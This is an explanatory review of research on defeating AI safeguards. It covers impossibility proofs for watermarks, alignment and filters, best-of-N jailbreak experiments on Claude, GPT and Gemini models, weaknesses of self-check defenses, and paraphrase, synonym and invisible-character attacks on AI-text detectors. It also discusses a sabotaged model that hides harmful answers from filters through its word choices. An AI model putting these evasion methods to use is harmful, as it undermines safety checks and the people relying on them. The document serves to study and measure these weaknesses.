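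According to the theorem, for every watermark there is an attacker who meets the two assumptions and can remove it without loss of quality. The probability of success is about half of 1 minus the false positive rate, or 45% for a test with a 10% false positive rate. The probability is halved because this version assumes that the walk works only when the original text is of at least median quality. If the walk also works for poorer originals, the probability approaches 90%. The number of changes the attacker must try is proportional to the walk's mixing time (the number of steps until its position barely depends on where it started) divided by the chance that a change preserves quality.

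Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet. They think judging an answer is no harder than writing one, so a model that can write a watermarked essay should be able to grade it, and better models should grade better. The attacker's changes require a prompt with many good answers, but a provider needs the same variety to watermark the text in the first place. Neither the watermark nor the attack is possible if the prompt is, for example, a sum with one correct answer.

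One test attacked three published watermarks in 200-token news articles written by Llama 2 7B. A smaller model replaced short stretches of text while other models checked the quality. For all three watermarks, the average detection score fell below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no preference, and the average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09. GPT-4 also strongly preferred the watermarked text to the smaller model's own articles in all 40 comparisons, so the smaller model could not have written comparable articles by itself. The test shows that a weak model paired with a quality checker can remove 2023 watermarks from short texts, but only GPT-4 assessed how much the attack damaged the text.

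*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions with people as well as models. The study used three watermarks and seven ways of changing the text, from single words to whole documents. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of runs on average, but only about 10% of runs counted as removals without loss of quality after volunteers compared the texts. The best automated judge scored 77% against human verdicts on a combined measure of accuracy, and its mistakes accumulate over a long walk. One of the whole-document methods took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps.

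Removal rates varied widely around the averages. Word replacement never removed one of the watermarks, while sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing removed another in 75% of runs, or an estimated 49% after human review. Each estimate is based on at most 20 reviewed texts. The attackers also had no access to the watermark test and had to stop after a fixed number of steps. Stopping at the lowest test score would have raised the average removal rate before human review from 26% to 36%. An attacker with access to the test could also repeat the whole process, and ten independent runs with a 10% chance of success each would give a 65% chance of at least one clean, unwatermarked text.

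Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether the result of the walk stops depending on the starting text. They gave a language model the altered texts, some after 1,000 word changes, and asked which of two originals each came from. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the correct original in the rest. This is good evidence that the walks did not mix as the theorem requires. However, an attacker doesn't need complete mixing, because a text can lose its watermark and still keep its subject and plot, as must have happened in many of the successful runs.

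Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on a judge or a random walk. They treat a watermark as a secret string of symbols behind the text. If the symbols are bits and an attacker can change more than half of them, no test can both recognize the altered string and reliably avoid flagging unmarked text. With q possible symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the string, because replacing every symbol with a random one changes that fraction on average and leaves a string unrelated to the key. They also showed that working codes exist below the limit.

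This result gives designers of such watermarks an exact target, but it covers only changes made to each symbol independently. It also doesn't show how much rewriting it takes to change half the bits. Cropping and resizing were enough to do that to one image watermark. Francati and colleagues expect text to require extensive edits that alter the content, which is consistent with the loss of quality that Harel-Canada's volunteers noticed.

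### Refusals that leave a small probability

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training reduces the bad part's weight, but not to zero. Their main theorem is that if the bad part has any weight, and its sentences differ enough from the good part's, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone.

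The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. A sentence that the bad part is more likely to produce increases that part's weight relative to the good part, and several such sentences multiply the effect. If β is the least average evidence per sentence, measured as a natural logarithm, a sufficient prompt length in sentences is

(1/β)·[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

where ε is how far the result may fall short of the bad part's own behavior. For models in Meta's Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. Taking 18 and 5, with ε at 0.01, the formula gives about five sentences, although the bad part starts with a weight of only one in 66 million.

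Training that makes the bad part 1,000 times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. An attacker who can choose the context therefore avoids most of the protection that the training gives against blind repetition. Wolf and colleagues found the same logarithmic weakness in a defense that generates n answers and releases the best-behaved one. This defense adds less than one sentence when n = 100 and β = 5. Starting the conversation with an instruction to behave well works better, because the attack must grow in proportion to the instruction's length.

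A test of the theory on Llama 2 13B used a retrained copy of the model as a stand-in for the model's badly behaved part. The original model's behavior shifted after roughly three sentences, close to the prediction, and a protective instruction delayed the shift by about one sentence. The tests measured traits such as disagreeableness, so they don't show that a model would give weapons instructions as readily.

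The theorem also requires that some part of the model stay bad after every possible prompt, which is a stronger condition than a small chance of a bad answer. Nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model and check. If a model never learned some dangerous fact, no prompt can bring it out. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory work as a guardrail, but a four-sentence limit would make most products useless. Their theorem doesn't cover separate classifiers, which could block the prompt or the answer.

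### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Input classifiers usually need much less computing than the model they protect, since otherwise they would be too expensive to run on every request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

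The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computing to solve, even with many processors. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it, then encodes it in the arbitrary word choices of an innocent prompt. The filter can't distinguish the result from an ordinary prompt because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. The model runs for long enough to solve it, recover the request and answer it. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain calculations have no shortcut.

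The theorem shows that such a model exists, but no ordinary chatbot looks for encrypted puzzles in its users' word choices. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that artificial-looking flaws in cryptography have often become real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a stronger version of the theorem applies to filters with any realistic amount of computing power. That version fits a deliberately sabotaged model better than one that makes mistakes.

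Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on output filters. For any model, there exist an altered model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the altered model's harmful answers from the original's safe ones, even if the filter uses more computing than the model. The harm is again hidden in the choice of words, so the model would have to encode usable instructions without mistakes, and the user would have to decode them. The two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 greatly lowered its score on science questions, so this is an obstacle for now.

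Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. A hidden request survives such a filter if it works like a watermark that resists the filter's edits. This is in tension with *Watermarks in the Sand*. If no watermark survives enough small edits that preserve quality, a defender could use the same kind of edits to remove hidden messages from prompts. This would take extra computing and would somewhat change what innocent users asked.

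Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internal workings. This matters most for an outside company or regulator that tries to guard a model it can only query. The developer can train the model and build filters that read its internal calculations, which the proofs do not rule out.

### What a proof of impossibility leaves open

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show how much work the attack takes. The random-walk theorem counts steps in units of a mixing time that nobody has measured for real text. If that time were a million steps, the theorem would still be true, but few students would use the attack. The theorem also doesn't show how much quality the text would lose with an imperfect judge, because the proof assumes a perfect one. A student may not want to remove a watermark if doing so lowers the essay's grade, while a spammer might accept much worse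 text.

None of these theorems includes the chance that a provider closes the attacker's account, which is a bigger risk for someone attempting jailbreaks than for someone rewriting text in private.

Repetition can also work against the person evading a detector. Suppose a student hands in ten paraphrased essays without being able to check them in advance, and each has a 90% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten pass is only 35%.

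## Laboratory experiments: repeating a refused request

The proofs do not establish how many attempts a real model withstands. Hughes and colleagues measured this in December 2024, in the experiment that gave best-of-N attacks their name. They sent each of the 159 HarmBench requests, none about copyrighted text, to a model up to 10,000 times. A program randomly altered each copy so that it looked badly typed but stayed readable. The program stopped once a judge flagged a response as harmful.

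Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain wording, 41% within 100 varied attempts, and 78% within 10,000. At that limit, GPT-4o answered 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant model, answered 50%. The $9 run on GPT-4o, with 100 attempts per request, got answers to about half of the requests. All of these models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the rates don't describe current models.

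On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A limit of 100 attempts would therefore have prevented less than half of the successes on the Claude and GPT models and at least 70% on the Gemini models. The method also worked when the researchers turned requests into speech or pictures of text. With up to 7,200 attempts, it got GPT-4o to comply with 56% of the requests shown as pictures, compared with 87% of typed requests, and got the model's voice version to comply with about 71% of spoken requests.

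Hughes and colleagues also tried to predict the final result from the first 1,000 attempts by extending the power law. Across text, pictures and speech, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models whose safeguards ultimately failed most often.

The same requests tended to be hard across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A developer can therefore use an old model to guess which requests will break first on a new one, but not how many attempts they will take, because those numbers varied widely. The exception was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce something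 harmful. It still broke on 52% of the requests, but its order of difficulty correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5. This low correlation is a point in favor of circuit breaking, because safeguards are worth combining when they fail on different requests.

### Many draws and no reliable key

These results have two possible explanations. The random changes might occasionally hit on a pattern that switches refusals off, which an attacker could then reuse. Or each change might just give the attacker another random chance of avoiding a refusal. Hughes and colleagues ran several further tests, which mostly support the second explanation.

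The researchers first repeated the requests without changing them. Within 500 attempts, random changes to the wording got the strongest text model from each of three companies to comply with between 24% and 68% of the requests, 3.5 to 22 times as many as the same number of attempts with the plain wording. At temperature 0, repeating the plain wording 500 times worked hardly better than trying it once. Most of the successes therefore come from the altered wording, and some from the model's own randomness.

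The attack still worked when the model's randomness was removed. Setting the temperature to 0 while continuing to vary the text reduced success by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smallest and largest losses among the text models. Lowering the temperature would therefore do little to stop this attack, because for some altered versions of a request, the model's most likely response is to answer.

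Hughes and colleagues then sent altered requests that had worked another 100 times each. On average, the typed requests worked again in only about 30% of the repeats, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found no connection between the kind of change and the subject of the request. When they showed the models lists of successful and failed versions, the models could not describe a difference.

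Resending a version that has worked once succeeds only 30% of the time, but that is far above the rate for an average attempt. If every version of a request had the same chance, resending a successful one would do no better than sending a new one, so some versions must be much better than others. Biroli later measured this on open models by collecting up to 300 answers to each of 100 altered versions of a request, and found that the chance of a harmful answer did vary from version to version. Even so, blocking every version that had ever worked would leave the attack about as strong as before, because the next run generates new ones.

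Adding another attack can make each attempt more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues added a known jailbreak that, on its own, had worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 6.3% of the requests. With it, random changes reached a 74% success rate in 274 attempts, compared with about 6,000 without it.

### When the safety verdict is also a draw

The safeguard can add randomness of its own. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues tested several defenses on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests in each test. One defense instructed the model to assess each request before answering. This self-check stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on Gemma-2-9B but protected no more requests than a classifier that missed far more attempts.

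The self-check looked strong when Zhang and colleagues tested the common attacks against it separately. A hundred attempts with random surface changes succeeded for 3% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B. A published disguise, which restates the request in another form, worked on fewer than 5% of single attempts on each model. But repeating the same disguised request 100 times succeeded for 67% of the requests on Llama, 22% on Qwen and 15% on Gemma. Repeating the plain request 100 times succeeded for only 7% on Llama, so repetition alone does not explain the increase.

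Repeating a request helps an attacker because the self-check makes a new, random decision on every attempt, and the attacker needs only one wrong verdict. If the check correctly calls a disguised request harmful 98 times in 100, sending that request 100 times will produce two wrong verdicts on average.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness by setting the temperature of the attacked model to 0. They compared the self-check with a defense that puts the same question to a separate model, whose verdict is always the same for the same text. The table shows how many of the 100 requests broke within 100 attempts, first with normal randomness and then without it. (The attack was a corrected version of the disguise, so the counts differ slightly from those above.)

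| Model | No defense | Self-check | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Without randomness, the self-check let far fewer requests through, while the other two columns changed much less. Most of the successes against the self-check had therefore come from resampling its verdict. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between the two defenses is too small to be certain. A fixed verdict can still be wrong, and on Gemma and Qwen the separate model let more requests through than the self-check did, even with normal randomness.

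The strength of a self-check depends heavily on the model that performs it. Qwen and Gemma turned their assessment into an explicit refusal in 97% of their responses, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 33%. It often wrote the assessment and then carried on with the task.

Zhang and colleagues suggest separating screening from answering. They also suggest using a self-check and a classifier together, because the two have different weaknesses. On Llama-3.1-8B, when the attacker repeated one disguised version of each request, the self-check failed on 67 requests and the classifier on 13. When the attacker made random surface changes, the self-check failed on 3 and the classifier on 16. When the attacker both disguised and reworded the requests, the self-check failed on 74 of 100 and the classifier on 57. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether using both safeguards together would stop these requests.

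A third defense in the same experiments answers several paraphrases of each request and takes a majority vote. In an ordinary test of single disguised attempts, it cut the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from about 50% to 33%. But when each request could be tried 100 times, the number that succeeded at least once fell by only two on Llama and four on Qwen. On Gemma-2-9B, that number fell further, from 97 to 54. Even these results overstate the defense's effectiveness, because Zhang and colleagues gave its voting step the request without the disguise.

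### Newer models

Feng and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. After 1,000 random text changes per request, they measured a success rate of 93%, or 89% by a second judge's count. Attacks on GPT-4o had needed 10,000 attempts to reach 89%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller model and only automated judges counted its failures, but it gives no sign that newer refusal training had solved the problem. A model trained to rewrite harmful requests needed fewer attempts, succeeding against GPT-4.1-mini on 84% of the requests within 20 attempts and on 93% within 50, by the more lenient judge's count.

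Small open models are vulnerable even to plain repetition. Zhang and colleagues found that sending each request 100 times unchanged got an undefended Llama-3.1-8B to comply with 52 of 100 requests. Paraphrasing raised this to 69, and random surface changes raised it to 89. These results fit the earlier finding that varying the wording works considerably better than resampling alone.

The strongest models of 2026 are harder to break, though the evidence on them comes from other kinds of attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed disguises, each applied once to every request, worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Together, the six worked on at most about 1% of the requests for Opus 4.8. An attacking model that read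 the responses and revised its prompts over up to three rounds succeeded much more often, on 8.5% of the requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

Part of Fable 5's lead came from returning empty responses, which it did for 44% of the attacks that all three models faced. Among the searches that drew a response, the success rates were close, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. For a defender, though, an empty response still means the attack failed. Fable 5.1, the newest model, was also the weakest against a single persuasive rewording, which worked on 7.6% of requests, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

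About half of the search's successes on the two Fable models came in the first round, and Franco concludes that further rounds gain an attacker little, but three rounds are too few to show this. The easy requests succeed first in every best-of-N experiment, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the success rate still rose from 41% after 100 attempts to 78% after 10,000. None of these studies made thousands of varied attempts per request on a 2026 frontier model, so we don't know how high the success rates for such models would rise. The classifiers that companies run around their models would lower those rates.

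### Measuring effort in computing

Counting attempts gives a random typing error the same weight as an hour of optimization. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead counted the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. They ran three attacks on ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with at most ten attempts per request. The attack that used the least computation put each request into a randomly chosen ready-made template. Another used a model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The third used the most computation and optimized a string of added text, which normally requires access to the attacked model's internals.

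Optimized text took more computing than templates, and the gap widened with model size. The computing needed to succeed on half of the requests grew twentyfold for optimized text but only 2.8-fold for templates between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Part of this growth occurred because larger models take more computing to run. Within ten attempts, templates still succeeded on 94% of the requests against the largest version, compared with 99% against the smallest.

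Later training sometimes undid earlier safety gains. Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training, resisted the attacks best after the first stage, in which it learned from example answers. Templates got that version to comply with 50% of the requests within ten attempts. The figure rose to 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

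Training aimed at safety had mixed effects too. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training:

| Attack, up to ten attempts | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting after each refusal | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
| Optimized text | 36% | 67% |

The extra training did not help against the optimized-text attack, possibly because it used harmful requests in natural language, which look nothing like optimized text. This doesn't explain why the model became weaker. Protection also varied by subject. With templates, breaking the safety-trained model on half of the harassment requests took about five times as much computation as on half of the cybercrime requests.

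*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* likewise reports that attacks which rewrite prompts achieve more per unit of computing than attacks which optimize them. It compares four kinds of attack across several model families and finds misinformation generally easier to elicit than other harms. The efficiency results suggest that a defender should worry first about attacks in ordinary language that need little computing, at least on open models.

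However, computing is an incomplete measure of effort. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would register as an attack requiring no effort, because someone else did the work of finding them. It also argues that such lists quickly lose their value as developers patch the entries. The templates in *Risk Under Pressure* depend on the same uncounted work, which partly explains why they appear to take so little effort. Random surface changes require almost no such work, since a program can generate new ones indefinitely.

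Money is a more natural unit for someone deciding whether an attack is worthwhile. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) prices each query at the provider's rates and assumes that the attacker saves money by trying a candidate jailbreak on a few requests before paying for a full test. By this measure, a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is cheaper to break than a model with ten variants of one weakness, even if the same number of jailbreaks work on both.

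For some attacks, the attacker's skill also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and attacked models, with attacks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the attacked model was more capable than its attacker. This helps the developers of the strongest models, as long as attackers have to argue or persuade. The finding is less relevant to attacks that make random changes to a request, because the program that makes the changes needs no such capability and still got past GPT-4o's safeguards.

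### Judges and useful answers

All of these rates depend on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. After one attempt per request, none of three automated judges found a success. After 100 attempts, a check for refusal phrases counted a success on every request. A trained classifier counted successes on 80% of requests, and a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was counted them on 50%. One of the researchers then read the answers and put the figure at about 42%.

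Much of the disagreement came from nonsensical answers that contained words from the request. The simplest check passed them because they included no refusal phrase. The personal reading was informal, but it agreed well with the strictest automated judge. Even 42% is a large rise from zero, so judge error accounts for only part of the effect of repetition.

The choice of judge can also move an attack from first to last in a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first under the refusal-phrase check, with a 96% success rate, but last under the language-model judge, with 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English.

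Checking flagged answers by hand prevents such errors but can introduce a different one. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, the attack on a request stopped when the judge flagged a response. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken, although the attacker still had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high numbers of attempts. This error makes their rates too low, but counting incomplete answers pushed the rates up. Switching off the Gemini models' optional safety filter probably did too, which they justified by saying that an attacker would do the same.

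Franco used five models from different companies to judge the flagged responses and counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed. Under this rule, Opus 4.8's failure rate for the search and the persuasive rewording together was 5.8%, compared with 10.4% if one judge had been enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. A stricter rule is not always more accurate. In a sample of Fable 5.1 answers that all five judges had called harmful, about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning. Many of these then supplied the requested content, so a judge that read only the opening would have missed them.

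Zhang and colleagues sorted the harmful answers by how useful they were, into those that only touched on the request, those that described the matter in general terms, and those that gave specifics someone could act on. When only the last kind counted as a success, the success rate of the repeated disguise against the self-check fell from 67% to 24% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22% to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 15% to 1% on Gemma-2-9B. The 1% for Gemma is a single request, too few to distinguish from zero. The judge agreed fairly well with human labels on 100 test answers, but none of those answers came from a best-of-N attack.

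The lower figures better measure the danger of content such as weapons instructions, which are of little use without specific details. Nguyen and colleagues note that other harms need a different standard. A threatening letter, for example, can cause harm without containing accurate or useful information.

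## Laboratory experiments: paraphrasing text to avoid AI-text detectors

A paraphrased text that evades an AI-text detector, like an answer from a jailbroken model, is useful only if it is still good enough for its purpose. A student who wants to pass off AI text as their own, for example, needs a version that still makes sense to a teacher. Since 2023, researchers have often measured how many paraphrased texts evade detectors, but less often how much paraphrasing damages the texts.

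### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on many texts labelled as human or AI, from which they learn differences in vocabulary, phrasing and structure. They work best on text that resembles their training examples. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, its 2019 model. The classifier caught more than 95% of GPT-2's text in five subject areas, but rarely more than 60% of the text from other models.

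Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, using the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Chatbots mostly choose words to which a language model assigns high probability, and people are less predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The human texts in RAID had an average perplexity of 9.1 when measured with a small Llama model, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT's texts and 5.0 for GPT-4's.

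DetectGPT, from 2023, makes small changes to a text and measures how far they lower its probability under a language model. The drop is usually larger for AI text than for human text, because the model that wrote the AI text had already picked likely words. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison with much less computation. Binoculars uses two language models and compares how surprising the text is with how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. This corrects for subjects where any text would be hard to predict.

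Rewording can interfere with both perplexity-based detectors and trained classifiers. If it makes one token in five a hundred times less likely and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/5), or about 2.5. That would raise the perplexity of a typical ChatGPT text from 3.4 to 8.5, almost the human average. Rewording can also remove the phrases that a trained classifier, which doesn't calculate these probabilities, learned to recognize.

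Rewording can also make AI text easier to detect, because the paraphraser is usually a language model whose own writing is predictable. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B paraphrase a sample of texts from older models. The originals had an average perplexity of 14.9, close to the 15.0 of human texts from the same collection. The paraphrases averaged 9.3, which means they were much more predictable.

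### What a 1% false positive rate means

Anyone using a detector has to choose the score above which to accuse a writer of using AI. A false positive rate of 1% produces 100 false accusations per 10,000 human-written essays, and a rate of 5% produces 500. Raising the threshold protects more innocent writers but lets more AI text through.

Average accuracy doesn't show how a detector trades off missing AI text against wrongly flagging human text. Suppose a university tests two detectors on 10,000 human essays and 10,000 AI essays. The first detects 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, so it is right 95% of the time. The second detects 89% and wrongly flags 1%, so it is right 94% of the time. The first has the better average accuracy, but it wrongly flags 500 human essays, compared with 100 for the second.

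Dugan and colleagues found that many detectors could reach the accuracy figures in popular reports only at high false positive rates. One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, had a false positive rate of at least 16.9% at every threshold they tried.

### The experiments of 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphraser called DIPPER. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, since translators word the same paragraph differently. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs, and the user can set how much it changes the vocabulary and the order. The researchers had three models write 300-token passages that continued Wikipedia articles or answered questions, then paraphrased each passage once and set every detector to a 1% false positive rate.

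DetectGPT detected 70.3% of Wikipedia-style passages from GPT-2 XL before paraphrasing, 28.7% after the lightest rewording and 4.6% after the heaviest. By an automatic measure, 94% of the most heavily reworded passages kept their meaning.

This well-known result comes from the only detector in the test, apart from a watermark check, that had worked well on unaltered text. OpenAI's classifier caught only 21.6% of the unaltered passages, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 13.9%. Even that detector, DetectGPT, caught only 14.3% of unaltered passages from a larger model, OPT-13B. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. These results are too old to show much about the commercial detectors of 2026.

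Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defense in which the company that runs the model stores everything the model writes, then searches the store for a close match to any suspect text someone submits. A paraphrase keeps most of the original's content, so the search can often find the original. This method doesn't depend on AI text reading differently from human text, so the researchers argued that the theoretical limit on detectors doesn't apply to it.

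They tested the search on two databases of 15 million AI texts each, again at a false positive rate of 1%. It found 97.3% of the paraphrased passages in a database based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. With only 1 million texts in each database, it found 98.3% and 90.0%. A larger database contains more texts that resemble an innocent person's essay by chance, so the provider has to require a closer match. A service with a million conversations a day would produce 15 million texts in about two weeks, and nobody knows how far detection would fall with several years of output.

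The search also works poorly on short text. It found fewer than 25% of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to match, and did best with 50 or more. It can't cover models that people run on their own computers, and keeping a permanent record of every answer puts users' privacy at risk.

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked this defense by paraphrasing each text several times in a row. They used 1,000 news passages of about 300 tokens, written by a small model, OPT-1.3B. The search still found almost all of them after one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five rounds.

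Repeated paraphrasing preserved most facts but noticeably changed the content of some texts. Human raters gave 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the content, and 89% at least 4 for grammar and quality. After five rounds of paraphrasing, the share scoring that high for content was 61%. In a separate check, a model answered questions using the paraphrased texts and was right 95.5% of the time after five rounds, compared with 97% for the originals.

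Retrieval can also implicate innocent writers. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay, which would put a near-copy in the provider's database, and then submit the original for checking. In the researchers' tests, the detector wrongly flagged the original every time.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested a version of best-of-N against OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught all of 1,000 GPT-2 passages, and about 92% after a small model had paraphrased each passage once. When the attacker could check ten paraphrases of each passage and keep the one with the lowest score, the classifier still caught 80%. If every paraphrase had an independent 8% chance of passing, it would have caught only about 43%. Repetition helped less than this, so the chance must have varied widely between passages, as it does between harmful requests.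 The test favored the classifier, because OpenAI had trained it on text from the same family of models.

### Many detectors and many alterations

Experiments on a few detectors can mislead, because an alteration that defeats one detector may help another. RAID was the first large attempt to address this problem. Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial, on more than 6 million texts from 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They applied 11 kinds of alteration and set the false positive rate at 5%. They assumed an attacker who had one try and knew nothing about the detector.

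One pass of DIPPER lowered detection by GLTR, an early predictability test, from 62.6% to 47.2%. Detection by Binoculars barely changed, going from 79.6% to 80.3%, while detection by the commercial Originality rose from 85.0% to 96.7%. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered detection by Binoculars to 43.5% but raised detection by Originality to 96.5%. Someone who doesn't know which detector a university uses can't be sure whether rewording will help. Despite some detectors' high scores, Dugan and colleagues opposed any use of detectors in disciplinary cases, because wrong accusations can do serious harm and the problem of false positives, especially for non-native English writers, was still unsolved.

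In an October 2026 re-test, *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on samples from RAID and a similar collection, DetectRL, using the stricter false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of AI texts in the RAID sample that each of five detectors caught. RADAR is a 2023 classifier whose developers trained it against a paraphraser.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased once | Synonyms |
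|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Average token probability | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

DIPPER, the paraphraser that had defeated DetectGPT in 2023, only slightly reduced detection by Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Substituting synonyms reduced it much more, because synonyms replace likely words with unlikely ones, whereas DIPPER adds likely words. Neither method much reduced detection by the two classifiers, but they had detected less than a quarter of the unaltered texts.

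When some students evade a detector, its flags also become weaker evidence against everyone it flags. Suppose 10,000 students write their own essays and 1,000 hand in AI text. At these detection rates and a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars would flag 740 guilty students and 100 innocent ones, so about one accusation in eight would be false. If all the guilty students swapped in synonyms, it would flag 300 of them and the same 100 innocent ones, and one accusation in four would be false.

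Paraphrasing lowered the detection rate of Binoculars at a strict threshold but raised its AUROC, which covers every threshold, from 0.85 to 0.94. It did both by making the scores of AI texts more alike. The AI texts that had looked least suspicious now scored above most human writing, which raised the AUROC, but fewer AI texts scored high enough to be flagged at the strict threshold. A developer who reported only the AUROC would conclude that paraphrasing had improved the detector.

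Shill and Nandi altered the human texts too, which few earlier tests had done. Invisible characters, which software can add to a page without changing how it looks, led Binoculars to flag 62% of human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. A simpler test of token probability flagged 98%. These are worst cases, since the benchmark adds such characters throughout a text. The problem is easy to fix, and removing the characters before scoring brought the 98% back to 1%. Cleaning cannot restore the original words of a paraphrase, however. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that cleaning largely removes surface alterations but that rewording remains difficult to handle.

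Weak rewriting tools can make AI text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 400 ChatGPT texts in two stages. Light rewriting made them easier to detect, because the small model added its own patterns. Heavier rewriting reduced the detection rate of the most affected classifier from 99.5% to 67.5%, at a default threshold with no fixed false positive rate. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) similarly found that asking Mistral 7B to make text sound more human made it easier to detect. But the classifier in that study also flagged 76.3% of formal human writing, so part of its success came from treating elaborate prose as a sign of AI.

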